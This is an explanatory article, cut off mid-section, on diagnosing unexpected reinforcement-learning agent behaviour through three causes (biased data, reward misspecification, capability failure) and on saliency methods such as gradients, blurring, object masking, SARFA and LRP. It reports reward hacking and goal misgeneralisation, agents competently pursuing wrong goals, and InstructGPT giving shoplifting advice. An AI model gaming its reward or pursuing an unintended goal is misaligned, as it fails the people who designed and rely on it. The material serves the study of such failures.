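# Diagnosing unexpected agent behaviour from policy explanations

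## Agents, policies and three causes of unexpected behaviour

A policy explanation is any account of why a trained agent acts as it does. It can be a heat map laid over the agent's camera image, a rule in words, an altered scene in which the agent would have acted differently, or a forecast of future reward. These agents play video games, move simulated bodies, drive cars or control robot arms. Most run on neural networks, and nobody can read the reasons for their actions directly from the numbers inside those networks. Engineers turn to explanations mainly when an agent that did well in training starts to behave unexpectedly. They then have to find out whether the fault lies in the training data, the reward, or the agent's ability to cope with an unfamiliar scene, because these faults can look alike from outside but need different repairs.

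### The parts of a learning agent

At each step, an agent receives an observation, such as a camera image, and responds with an action. Its policy is the rule that determines the action from what it has observed. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes this as $a_t = \pi(z_t)$, where $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, $\pi$ is the policy and $z_t$ is whatever the agent retains from its observations so far. In the simplest case, a single observation contains everything relevant to choosing an action, and the policy uses that observation directly.

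In reinforcement learning the designers write a reward function, which attaches a number to each action in each situation. A training algorithm then adjusts the policy by trial and error so that the expected sum of these numbers rises:

$$V_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t, a_t) \,\middle|\, s_0\right]$$

Here $V_\pi$ is the value function, $R$ is the reward function, $s_0$ is the starting situation, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over all possible random outcomes along the way. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes reward as a measure of performance at this moment and value as a measure of performance over the long run. Many agents learn an approximation of $V_\pi$, called the value estimate, together with the policy. A robot one metre from its target may have collected no reward yet, but its value estimate should already be high. Designers often also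 discount rewards, multiplying a reward that arrives after $t$ steps by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ a little below 1, so that early rewards count for more.

Imitation learning does not need a reward function. An expert, usually a person, demonstrates the task, and the policy learns to reproduce what the expert did. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, the algorithm fits a mapping from the expert's observations to the expert's actions, much as an image classifier learns labels from pictures. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) points to a weakness of this method. After training, the policy's own actions determine which situations come next, so these can differ from the situations that the expert's actions produced in the training data.

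The training distribution is the set of scenes an agent can encounter in training and how often each kind occurs. Much of the analysis below depends on which kinds of scene are missing from it.

### Why a high score does not reveal the reason

Two rules that produce the same action in every scene of the training distribution earn the same score, so more test scenes from that distribution can't show which one an agent has learned. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a small example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures of the same kind but did no better than chance when the shapes were elsewhere. At least three rules fitted the training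 pictures: one based on shape, one on the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), and one on location. The network used location, whereas people would use shape. Geirhos and colleagues note in a footnote that the design of a convolutional network, the usual kind for images, would have prevented this shortcut. Which rule a network learns therefore depends partly on its architecture.

A policy that predicts an expert's actions better can even perform worse when it acts. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from an earlier study in which two cloned policies of identical design learned to drive in a near-photorealistic video game. One of them also received a record of the car's recent path. It predicted the expert's actions better on held-out demonstrations (a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99, where lower is better), but when it drove, it collided nearly twice as often and its distance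 score was little more than half the other's. The likely reason is that the recent path reveals the previous action, which usually resembles the next one, so a policy can predict well by repeating it. De Haan and colleagues proposed this explanation; the original study had not traced the difference to this cause.

Reinforcement learning agents can also score well by relying on the wrong cues. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) reports that agents with high scores at the video game Pong could no longer catch the ball once the opponent's paddle was invisible, even though their heat maps had looked sensible. Saliency methods, which produce such maps, can help explain how an agent achieves its score, but the maps also need checking.

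### One robot, three faults

The rest of the discussion uses an invented example in which engineers want a robot to fetch a red box from a room with two shelves. They build the robot three times, and something different goes wrong each time.

In version one, the reward is correct. The robot earns 1 for delivering the red box and nothing otherwise, but in every training episode the red box was on the left shelf. "Go to the red box" and "go to the left shelf and take what is there" therefore lead to the same movements and the same reward, and the trained robot may follow either. This is an example of biased data, meaning a training set in which a feature irrelevant to the task accompanies the right action or the reward. That feature, here the shelf, is called a spurious cue. Imitation learning has the same problem. *CIVIL* (2025), a paper on visual imitation learning, describes a robot that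 should grasp a cup but may instead infer the cup's position from a bowl that was consistently placed relative to it, and the resulting policy can succeed in every training case.

Version two has boxes of several colours in many different places, so the data are fine. But the reward function gives 1 for touching any box, and the episode ends at the first touch. Suppose a blue box is four steps away, the red one is ten steps away, and the discount is $\gamma = 0.9$. Touching the blue box is worth $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$ and touching the red one is worth $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$, so the robot touches the blue box. The training algorithm has worked correctly, but the reward function scores the unwanted behaviour above the intended one. This is called reward misspecification, or a reward error for short. The term also covers cases where the two behaviours tie.

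In version three the reward is correct and the boxes vary, but the robot was trained only under white ceiling lights. When somebody switches on an orange lamp in the evening, the robot no longer recognises the red box, and its arm hovers beside the shelf or gropes at the edge of it. This is a capability failure, because the robot stops behaving competently in a scene unlike those it was trained in. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, produced one in a simulated world by turning an agent's view upside down, after which it simply got stuck.

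### Where the categories overlap

"Biased data" describes where a wrong rule came from and "poor generalisation" describes when it shows, so a single fault can be both. As long as the red box stays on the left shelf, version one has no visible defect. If the red box is moved to the right shelf and a blue box put in its place, a robot that has learned the shelf rule will drive to the left shelf, steer round the chair in its way, grip the blue box firmly and deliver it. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, formally defined this pattern as one where an agent earns little reward in a changed environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward. Version one is now a case of goal misgeneralisation, although only the room has changed. Shah and colleagues apply the same label to image classifiers that rely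 on spurious cues, including one that was more likely to call a skin lesion malignant when the picture contained a ruler.

Biased data need not lead an agent to pursue a wrong goal competently. The robot might still have learned the colour rule, or it might have learned a wrong rule that left it with no coherent behaviour in new conditions. De Haan and colleagues describe a cloned driving policy whose camera image includes the dashboard brake light. In the demonstrations the light is on whenever the expert is braking, so the policy learns to brake only when the light is on, and it drives badly on the road. It is hard to name any goal that this car pursues competently, so "capability failure" seems the better description, with biased data as its source.

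Reward errors can also go unnoticed in training. If the programmer of version one had written "give 1 for delivering whatever stands on the left shelf", every number recorded in training would be the same, and the robot would make the same mistake with the blue box, but it would now receive full reward for it. Langosco and colleagues concede that a misspecified reward can produce failures much like goal misgeneralisation when the designer's proxy for the goal works in training but fails elsewhere. Shah and colleagues distinguish three objectives: the ideal objective that the designers have in mind, the design objective that they write down, and the revealed objective that best describes what the system does. A gap between the ideal and design objectives is a reward error, while a gap between the design and revealed objectives is goal misgeneralisation. Both gaps can occur in one system, as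 *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) also points out.

Version three could also be called a data problem, since the engineers never varied the lighting. The difference is that training only under white light made the data narrow but did not give the robot a competing rule that could find the box for the wrong reason.

### Three questions that separate them

Langosco and colleagues distinguish a misspecified reward, under which the unwanted behaviour scores well, from goal misgeneralisation, in which it scores poorly. The test is whether the written reward ranks the unwanted behaviour at least as high as the intended one, and it has to be applied in a scene where the two behaviours differ. The rewards logged during training don't help with version one, because the shelf rule and the colour rule earned the same reward there. When the red box is on the right shelf, the correct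 reward function gives the robot nothing for delivering the blue box, so the answer is no for version one, whereas it is yes for version two.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made the idea of ranking exact. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the value of a policy under the true reward and $J_2(\pi)$ its value under the written one. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

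$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

In their example, a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1, but the written reward counts only the attic. It therefore ranks cleaning the attic (1) above cleaning the other two rooms (0), while the true values are 1 and 2. Their definition requires a strict reversal, which excludes ties. Diagnosis should include ties, because the written reward does not steer training towards the intended behaviour when both behaviours score the same.

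Skalse and colleagues also proved that, when all policies are considered, including those that choose at random, a written reward is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards gives all policies the same value. Almost any practical reward therefore misranks some pair of policies, so finding such a pair explains little. The diagnosis depends on whether the reward favours the particular behaviour that the engineers observed. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking more narrowly, as cases where the optimised policy earns less true reward than some base policy, such as typical human driving.

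Sometimes nobody can tell with confidence which cause is responsible. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI tuned on human preferences, which gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. This may be goal misgeneralisation, if the training contained few harmful requests and the model carried "be informative" over to them. It may also be a reward error, since the people who rated its answers were told to put helpfulness before harmlessness and may have rewarded such advice. Shah and colleagues do not decide between these explanations.

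*Did two features always occur together in training?* For version one, the engineers can check the logs and find that the red box was on the left shelf every time. But a robot could still learn to go to the left shelf if the box were occasionally elsewhere, as *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows. If the reward is scaled so that an episode yields at most 1, and the box is elsewhere in a fraction $\alpha$ of the training episodes, a robot that always goes to the left shelf loses at most $\alpha$ on average. The shelf rule can therefore survive if training stops anywhere within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible score and $\alpha$ is no larger than $\varepsilon$. In the paper's experiments with standard training, agents in two of three maze games learned the right goal only when about 10 per cent of levels distinguished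 it from the wrong one. The third game needed about 1 per cent. The paper assumes that the reward is correct in those rare levels, but notes that real reward functions may be wrong in such cases, which leads back to the first question.

A yes to the second question shows only that the policy had an opportunity. To find out whether the policy took it, engineers need to intervene by moving the box and watching what the agent does. They can also only look up pairs of features they have thought of, and they are much more likely to think of the shelf than of a faint reflection on the box.

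The three versions differ in whether the fault appears only in new scenes and whether the behaviour there is still competent. Version two misbehaves from the first day, in scenes just like those it was trained on. Versions one and three misbehave only after a change, but version one still acts competently, neatly delivering a blue box, while version three's arm gropes at a shelf.

Competence is hard to define. Langosco and colleagues compare the probability of the agent's path under a mixture of policies that each pursue some reward with its probability under a mixture of policies that have no goal. If the first is higher and the reward is low, they call the behaviour goal misgeneralisation. They admit that the calculation quickly becomes intractable outside small worlds. Shah and colleagues provisionally define a system as capable of a task if a little further tuning is enough to make it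 do the task well. This can give an odd result in version three if the robot, under the orange lamp, neatly delivers an orange box instead of the red one. Most people would call that a failure to recognise a colour. But if a few minutes of retraining under the lamp would fix it, the robot was already capable by this definition. It was also visibly pursuing something, so the case would count as goal misgeneralisation. In practice, observers judge competence by eye and will disagree about cases like this one.

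The distinction still matters when choosing a repair. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a learned model of how the world responds to its actions. Improving that model would probably reduce capability failures. But if the agent has learned to value the wrong outcomes, the same improvement can make matters worse, because the agent plans more competently towards them. A better gripper would help the robot in version three very little, and would make the robot in version one deliver the blue box more reliably.

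## Measuring which objects influence a policy

Engineers who suspect that the fetching robot follows the shelf instead of the colour can start by measuring how strongly each part of its camera image affects its output. A saliency map displays these measurements as a heat map over the image. Researchers often say that the agent "attends to" the brightest regions, but they mean only that those regions have a large measured influence on the output. The phrase does not refer to the attention layers of a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. Different methods for computing influence measure different quantities, so two correctly computed maps of the same policy can disagree.

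A policy small enough to work out by hand makes the differences easier to see. Suppose that in a game like Pong the policy computes a single score for moving its paddle up:

$$\text{score} = 0.2 \times \text{ball position} + 0.8 \times \text{opponent position}$$

Both positions are 10, so the score is 10. The formula itself shows that the opponent matters more than the ball. The methods below are attempts to recover the same information about a trained network, either by observing it from outside or by examining its many thousands of weights.

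### Gradients

The gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one input changes by a tiny amount. In the example it is 0.2 for the ball and 0.8 for the opponent, or 20 and 80 per cent of the total. Iyer, Li and colleagues, in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, describe the version for agents that learn $Q(s,a)$, a forecast of the total reward that follows from taking action $a$ in scene $s$. Close to a particular scene $s_0$, a straight-line approximation can stand in for the network:

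$$Q(s,a) \approx w^T s + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial Q(s,a)}{\partial s}\right|_{s_0}$$

Each pixel has its own entry in $w$, and a large entry means that a very small change to that pixel shifts the forecast. One backward pass through the network produces all the entries, so the method needs little computation.

The approximation holds only for tiny changes. If a score rises as the ball comes closer and then levels off, the gradient on the flat part is zero, even though removing the ball would make the score drop sharply. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) note that changing an image in the direction of the gradient tends to produce a picture unlike any the game could display, and they found gradient maps of game-playing agents hard to interpret. SmoothGrad, a variant of the method, averages the gradients over several copies of the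 image with random noise added. This removes some of the speckle but still relies on small changes.

### Blurring part of the image

The main alternative is to alter a piece of the image and see how far the output moves. What goes in its place matters. A grey square hides the ball, but it also adds a new colour and four new edges, and the network may react to those. Greydanus and colleagues therefore blur a small region:

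$$\Phi(I_t,i,j) = I_t \odot (1-M(i,j)) + A(I_t) \odot M(i,j)$$

Here $I_t$ is the frame at time $t$, $A(I_t)$ is a blurred copy of it, and $\odot$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The mask $M(i,j)$ is largest at the point $(i,j)$ and fades with distance, so the new frame is blurred around that point and sharp elsewhere. If the ball is there, the blur gives the policy less precise information about its position.

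The network then processes the original and the altered frame. Greydanus and colleagues compare the action scores, also called logits, which are the raw numbers that the network computes for each action before turning them into probabilities:

$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\|\pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t})\right\|^2$$

Here $\pi_u$ is the list of action scores, $I_{1:t}$ is the frames so far, and $I'_{1:t}$ is the same frames with the latest one blurred. The squared double bars mean the sum of the squared changes over all actions. Comparing probabilities instead gave less sharp maps. Producing a full map requires repeating the calculation across the frame, which was 80 by 80 pixels in these experiments. Sampling every fifth pixel in each direction cut the work from 6,400 blurred frames to 256.

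For the two-object policy, setting a position to 0 can replace the blur. Removing the ball lowers the score from 10 to 8, which gives a saliency of $\frac{1}{2} \times 2^2 = 2$. Removing the opponent lowers it from 10 to 2, which gives $\frac{1}{2} \times 8^2 = 32$. The ball's share is therefore about 6 per cent and the opponent's about 94, compared with 20 and 80 using gradients. Both methods rank the opponent first, but squaring turns a ratio of four to one into sixteen to one. Saying that a policy gives 94 per cent of its attention to the opponent therefore means little without stating the method used.

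Gradients and removal can even rank the objects differently. If the ball moves to 60 and the opponent stays at 10, removing the ball lowers the score by 12 and removing the opponent lowers it by 8. Removal therefore ranks the ball first, with a saliency of 72 against 32. The gradients are still 0.2 for the ball and 0.8 for the opponent, which ranks the opponent first. Gradients measure how quickly the score changes as an object moves, whereas removal measures how much of the current score would disappear without the object.

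The result of removing an object also depends on the value that replaces it. Zero is itself a position, perhaps the bottom edge of the screen. If the engineers had used the average position instead, and that happened to be 10, neither replacement would have changed anything and both objects would have scored zero. Blurring requires a similar choice about how wide and how strong the blur should be. Greydanus and colleagues point out that their difference approximates a gradient in the direction of the blur, a change that at least makes visual sense.

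Their agents have two outputs, the policy and the value estimate, and each has its own map. The second uses the change in the forecast $V^\pi$:

$$S_{V^\pi}(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\|V^\pi(I_{1:t}) - V^\pi(I'_{1:t})\right\|^2$$

An object can matter for an agent's choice of action and hardly at all for its forecast of reward, or the reverse. In Space Invaders, a game about shooting aliens, the policy map highlighted an alien when the agent began to aim at it. The value map highlighted it later, when the reward for hitting it was close. Explaining why the agent moved left therefore requires the policy map, while the value map shows which objects the agent's forecast of reward depends on.

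Neither map covers everything these agents use, because the method blurs only the latest frame and the agents also carry a memory from frame to frame. An object can therefore seem unimportant because the memory already holds the information about it that the policy needs. Greydanus and colleagues made a first attempt at measuring the memory's influence by shrinking its values by 1 per cent. In Pong and Breakout, this changed the policy most just before the ball reached the paddle, but they warn that any disturbance might have its largest effect at that moment.

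### Masking whole objects

A blurred patch may cover half a ghost and a stretch of wall. Iyer and colleagues instead remove one object at a time. Their program finds objects by template matching, which means sliding a small picture of each kind of object across the screen and looking for close matches. It paints over each object it finds with the background colour, and the object's influence is

$$w = Q(s,a) - Q(s_o,a)$$

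where $s_o$ is the scene without the object. This number keeps its sign, which squaring destroys. A positive $w$ marks what Iyer and colleagues call a "good" object, one whose removal lowers the forecast reward, such as a pellet that Ms Pacman is about to eat. A negative $w$ marks a "bad" one, since the forecast improves once it has gone. For the two-object policy, treating its score as $Q$, the results are 2 and 8, or 20 and 80 per cent again. The cost grows with the number of objects instead of the number of pixels.

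Sundar (2018), in *Transparency in Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks*, extended the method. Templates require someone to supply a picture of every object, so Sundar instead used a program that automatically segments the image by grouping neighbouring pixels of similar intensity. Another program filled the gap left by each removed object using the surrounding pixels. Sundar also reversed the subtraction to $Q(s_o,a) - Q(s,a)$, so a negative number marks an object that supports the action. Readers comparing maps from the two works need to check the sign convention.

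### Separating the chosen action from the alternatives

An object can change an agent's forecasts without explaining its choice. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) shows this with a chess position in which the program Stockfish, playing white, moves a bishop to b6 and traps black's rook and queen. White's queen has no part in the tactic, but removing it makes white's position much worse whatever the move, so both blur-style scoring and object masking rate it as important. A black pawn on c6 causes a different error. Removing it leaves the value of the bishop's move unchanged but makes another move more attractive. This shifts the policy as a whole, so a formula that adds up changes over all actions gives the pawn a high score.

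Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), handles the two errors separately. Let $\hat{a}$ be the chosen action, $s$ the original scene and $s'$ the scene without the object. The first step turns the forecasts into a relative preference $p$ for the chosen action. In the formula, $b$ runs over all the actions, and $p'$ is the same quantity computed for $s'$:

$$p = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat{a})}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}}, \qquad \Delta p = p - p'$$

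If removing the queen lowers every forecast by the same amount, the preferences do not move and $\Delta p$ is zero. Puri and colleagues call this property specificity. The second step leaves out the chosen action, computes the preferences among the remaining actions before and after the removal, and measures how far they have moved with the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they separate. This gives a relevance term $K$, and the saliency is the harmonic mean of the two quantities:

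$$K = \frac{1}{1+D_{KL}}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K+\Delta p}$$

The harmonic mean stays low if either quantity is low.

Suppose an agent forecasts 2 for moving up, 1 for staying still and 0 for moving down, and chooses up. If removing an object lowers all three forecasts by 1, SARFA gives the object a saliency of 0, whereas object masking would give it 1. If removing an object lowers only the forecast for up, from 2 to 0, then $\Delta p \approx 0.45$, $K = 1$ and $S \approx 0.62$. If removing an object like the pawn leaves up at 2 but raises staying still from 1 to 3, then $\Delta p \approx 0.41$, $K \approx 0.85$ and $S \approx 0.55$. SARFA removes the first error completely in this example, but it reduces the second only a little, because raising one alternative also lowers the relative preference for up. The numbers also depend on the units of reward, since multiplying every forecast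 by ten changes the preferences.

To test the method, Puri and colleagues asked three strong players to mark the pieces that mattered for the correct move in each of 100 chess puzzles. SARFA was better than the two earlier methods at ranking the marked pieces above the others. Its area under the curve was 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and it stayed at 0.92 when the researchers removed a randomly chosen unimportant piece from every board. However, the experts marked what matters in the position, so if a program found the right move for an odd reason, an accurate map of what influenced it would disagree with them.

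Puri and colleagues list further limits, most of which apply to any method that works by removal. Such a method cannot measure the importance of something absent, such as the empty file a rook will move along. It can also create scenes that the rules do not allow, such as Pong without a paddle. Finally, it tests features one at a time, so it can miss features that matter jointly. Suppose a policy's score is the larger of two numbers, the position of the ball and the position of its shadow, and both are 10. Removing either one leaves the score at 10, so both get zero saliency, although they determine the score entirely.

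### Tracing the output back through the network

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, alters nothing in the image. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used it on image classifiers and game-playing agents. The calculation starts with the network's output and works backwards. At each layer it divides every neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed into it:

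$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{q_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} q_{i'j}} R_j$$

In this formula, $R_j$ is the relevance of neuron $j$ in the later layer, and $q_{ij}$ measures how much neuron $i$ in the earlier layer contributed to neuron $j$. Because each neuron passes on all the relevance it receives, the pixel scores add up to the output, $\sum_p R_p = f(x)$. LRP divides up the output the network actually produced, whereas a gradient describes how the output would change for nearby inputs. If contribution means weight times input, the ball in the two-object policy receives 2 and the opponent 8, which add up to the score of 10.

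But there are several ways to define $q_{ij}$. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) counts only positive contributions in most layers of its game-playing networks. For the first layer, it uses a rule that distributes relevance in proportion to the squared weights and ignores the input values. That rule gives $0.2^2/(0.2^2+0.8^2)$, or about 6 per cent, to the ball in the two-object policy and 94 per cent to the opponent. So LRP can reproduce either pair of percentages, depending on the rule.

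| Method | Question it answers | What it needs | Ball and opponent in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How steeply does the output respond to a tiny change here? | The network's weights | 20% and 80% |
| Blurring | How far do the action scores, or the value estimate, move when this region loses detail? | The ability to run the policy on altered images | 6% and 94% |
| Object masking | How much does the forecast for this action rise or fall without the object? | The same, and a way to find objects | 20% and 80% |
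| SARFA | Does the object favour this action over the alternatives? | Forecasts for every action | Needs more than one action |
| LRP | How much of the present output came through this input? | The network's weights | 20% and 80%, or 6% and 94% |

The choice of method often depends on access to the policy's internals. Stockfish, as Puri and colleagues used it, is a search program that can't be differentiated, so gradients and LRP can't be used, but it is still possible to remove a piece from the board and generate new forecasts. When the weights are available, LRP is much faster than blurring.

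Sundar tried to compare methods by accuracy, using one trained Ms Pacman agent. The test erased 9-by-9-pixel blocks around each map's most important points, in descending order, and recorded how quickly the agent's preference for its chosen action fell. Object masking scored highest. GradCAM, a gradient method that works from the last image-processing layer, scored lowest, and at some stages erasing its top-ranked regions strengthened the preference. The evidence comes from one agent playing one episode, and a test that erases parts of the image may favour object masking, which does the same.

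### From pixels to objects

With only a heat map, a person has to judge by eye whether the ball or the paddle is brighter. To get a number for each object, somebody has to specify which pixels belong to it and then combine their scores. Adding the scores and averaging them can rank the objects in opposite orders. If a ball covers 4 pixels with a saliency of 6 each and a paddle covers 40 pixels with a saliency of 1 each, the paddle has the higher total (40 to 24) but the ball has the higher average (6 to 1). Beylier and colleagues use totals. Lapuschkin and colleagues use averages in their analysis of Breakout, dividing the mean relevance of an object's pixels by the mean over the whole frame.

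Their measure, the hierarchical attention profile, gives each object $o_j$ the score

$$h(o_j) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\sum_{k \in S} R_k^{(\text{output})}(x)\, R_j^{(k)}(x), \qquad R_j^{(k)}(x) = \sum_{p \in P_{o_j}} R_p^{(k)}(x)$$

$X$ is a set of labelled inputs, $P_{o_j}$ is the set of pixels that belong to the object, and $S$ is a selection of neurons in the last layer before the output. The program runs LRP twice, first from the output to that layer, which gives each neuron $k$ a relevance $R_k^{(\text{output})}$. $S$ is the smallest group of neurons that together hold at least 90 per cent of the layer's relevance. The second pass starts from each neuron in $S$ separately and traces its relevance down to the pixels. For each object, the program sums the relevance of its pixels, weights the sum by the neuron's own relevance, adds the results over the neurons and averages over the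 inputs.

For example, if a layer has three neurons that hold 60, 32 and 8 per cent of the relevance, the first two together hold 92 per cent. This passes the 90 per cent threshold, so the method ignores the third. If the first neuron draws 0.1 of its relevance from the ball and 0.7 from the opponent, and the second draws 0.5 and 0.3, the ball's score is $0.60 \times 0.1 + 0.32 \times 0.5 = 0.22$ and the opponent's is about 0.52. The ball therefore has 30 per cent of their combined score and the opponent has 70 per cent. The threshold selects neurons rather than pixels, so a dim object still counts if one of the selected neurons responds to it. Beylier and colleagues introduced the threshold to save time and reduce noise.

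They use 50 labelled inputs for each environment, each a stack of four consecutive frames in the games. They took three inputs from each of ten untrained and ten trained agents, then kept 50 of the 60. They use the same 50 for every agent and every stage of training, so any change in a profile must come from the network's weights. Varying the number of inputs changed the values but left the overall pattern much the same, even with small sets. Using fresh inputs at each stage also gave similar results in Breakout, although the size of some shifts early in training differed.

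An input qualifies only if every object is present and none overlap. This keeps the labels clean, but it leaves out some important moments, such as a ghost catching Ms Pacman. A policy that relies on a different cue at those moments would have a normal-looking profile.

Beylier and colleagues also computed simpler profiles from gradients, SmoothGrad and blurring by adding up each object's saliency directly. These profiles measure influence on the last hidden layer. In two of the four learning algorithms they study, that layer feeds both the policy and the value estimate, so the profiles don't separate influence on the policy from influence on the value estimate, which Greydanus and colleagues mapped separately.

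### Object size and the need for labels

Adding up pixels favours large objects. Beylier and colleagues doubled the size of the ball in a custom version of Pong and left the paddles unchanged. The ball's share rose substantially even before training, when the network could not have learned anything about balls. But part of the effect after training seems to reflect a change in strategy. Agents with the larger ball learned the game in about 2 million steps instead of 3 million, and the paddles' share fell as they learned, which suggests that they relied more on tracking the ball. Beylier and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the measurement bias from the change in strategy.

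Averaging over an object's pixels reduces this bias but creates another, since a few bright pixels can then outweigh a large object that matters as a whole. Comparing the same object across agents, or across stages of training, is safer if the images are identical. The ball then covers the same number of pixels every time, so its size cannot explain a difference between two agents. Size can still distort a comparison between the ball and the paddle within a single profile. Beylier and colleagues mostly compare the same object across agents or training stages when they study algorithms, rewards and sensory channels.

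Objects have to be labelled before the analysis starts. For the Atari games, Beylier and colleagues read the positions of moving objects from the game's memory and set the positions of fixed objects by hand. For a simulated body, the physics software supplied the labels. Neither method is available for a camera in a real room. If the engineers of the fetching robot label only the red box, the blue box and the arm, the shelf is treated as background. A profile computed over the three labelled objects would still add up to 100 per cent, and could give the red box by far the largest share even if the shelf had more influence than all three together.

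Reporting the background's share of the saliency would help expose the omission, but that share also depends on the method. In the custom Pong games, gradients, SmoothGrad and blurring each placed more than 60 per cent of the saliency on the background, while LRP placed most of it on the objects. Beylier and colleagues take this as a reason to prefer LRP. LRP gives cleaner object scores, whereas the other methods may assign some of a paddle's saliency to the score display when the paddle is beside it, near the top wall. But nobody knows the correct share, so a map that shows little saliency on the background could understate how much the policy uses it.

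The effect of labelling errors depends on how finely the labels divide the scene. Beylier and colleagues tested this on one agent trained to park a remote-controlled car, using four levels of detail, from a few whole objects to every geometric part. Deleting labels distorted the profile most when the objects were few and large, while swapping labels distorted it most at the finest level. Automatic segmentation would avoid manual labelling, but Sundar's version merges any region smaller than 5 pixels with its surroundings, so it may miss a spurious cue that small. Distances and velocities are even harder to label because they don't correspond to any particular set of pixels.

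## From influence on a map to reliance in behaviour

When a heat map highlights the red box, the fetching robot's engineers may conclude that the robot goes to the box because it is red, and that it will still do so after someone moves the box to the other shelf. The map supports this conclusion only if five premises are true, and any of them can be false even if the ones before it are true.

First, changing the box's pixels has to change the policy's output. A map alone isn't enough to show this, because every map depends on one particular kind of change, such as a blur, and some methods produce almost the same map whatever the network has learned. Engineers therefore need to check that the map changes when the network's weights change, and that altering the pixels in a different way gives a similar result.

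The engineers also have to establish which object the influential pixels represent. A bright patch over the box usually covers some of the shelf behind it, so the network may be responding to the shelf's edge. The engineers can test this by replacing the box and leaving the shelf unchanged, then doing the reverse.

A further premise is that the agent represents the red box, meaning that something inside the network responds to it whatever its position or lighting. A network that responds to any dark patch in the upper left of the image would produce the same map as long as the box stayed on the left shelf. Researchers can test this premise by moving the box, resizing it and changing the light, or by altering the network's internal activity directly.

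Even a robot that represents the box may not use it the way the observer assumes. It might steer by the shelf and use the box only to judge when to close its gripper. The box would then influence the output, but the robot would still drive to the left shelf even if the box were no longer there. The engineers have to move the box and watch the whole journey, because a single action shows too little about how the robot uses the box.

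Finally, the robot has to behave the same way in other scenes. Checking this takes repeated tests in the kinds of rooms and lighting where the robot will work, and no number of tests covers every case.

### How often researchers test their readings

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, surveyed what researchers infer from saliency maps of game-playing agents. They started from 90 papers and found 46 claims in 11 of them. In every claim, the researchers treated the bright regions as the agent's focus. In 40, they went on to explain the agent's behaviour, but they offered further experimental evidence for only 3.

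Those three claims came from two papers. One team suspected from its maps that a Ms Pacman agent had memorised its movements, so it put an extra pellet beside a path the agent had taken in training. The agent didn't eat the pellet and moved as before. When the same team inverted a triangular formation of ships in Space Invaders, the agent still shot from the left and failed to clear them. The other team thought that an agent steering a submarine in Seaquest had not learned to surface when its oxygen ran low, and after watching several more games, the team found that suffocation was the main cause of death.

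Some of the remaining claims would be hard to test. One was that a Seaquest agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy, and Atrey and colleagues see no clear way to refute a claim about misunderstanding. The survey's proportions call for some caution because 17 of the 46 claims come from a single paper. An untested claim may also still be true.

Atrey and colleagues recommend stating such claims in a standard form: a set of objects is salient, which implies that the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. A researcher who fills in all three parts can look for a scene where the prediction fails.

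### Three kinds of intervention

Atrey and colleagues sort changes to a scene into three kinds. A distortion, such as blurring, alters pixels but not the state of the game or anything a person would name in it. A semantics-preserving intervention changes the state of the game but keeps the concept under test, as when the experimenter mirrors the screen across a line of symmetry. A fat-hand intervention is meant to change one thing but accidentally changes others. For instance, moving the player also changes its distance from every enemy.

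Whether an intervention preserves the meaning of a scene depends on the concept. Mirroring the robot's room preserves "red box on a shelf" but not "red box on the left shelf", so it is a good way to tell the two rules apart.

Most saliency methods distort frames into images that the game could never display. The network was not trained on such images, so its output for them may mean little. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) builds this concern into its definition of faithfulness, the property of reflecting how a model works. The scores must predict the effects of a chosen family of interventions within a stated tolerance, and training must have prepared the model for the altered inputs. Blurred frames would fail the second condition for an agent trained only on sharp ones.

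### Three claims put to the test

Atrey and colleagues tested three claims on agents that play Breakout and Amidar. They used ToyBox, a version of these games that lets the experimenter set the state directly, and made gradient, blurring and object-masking maps of the altered scenes.

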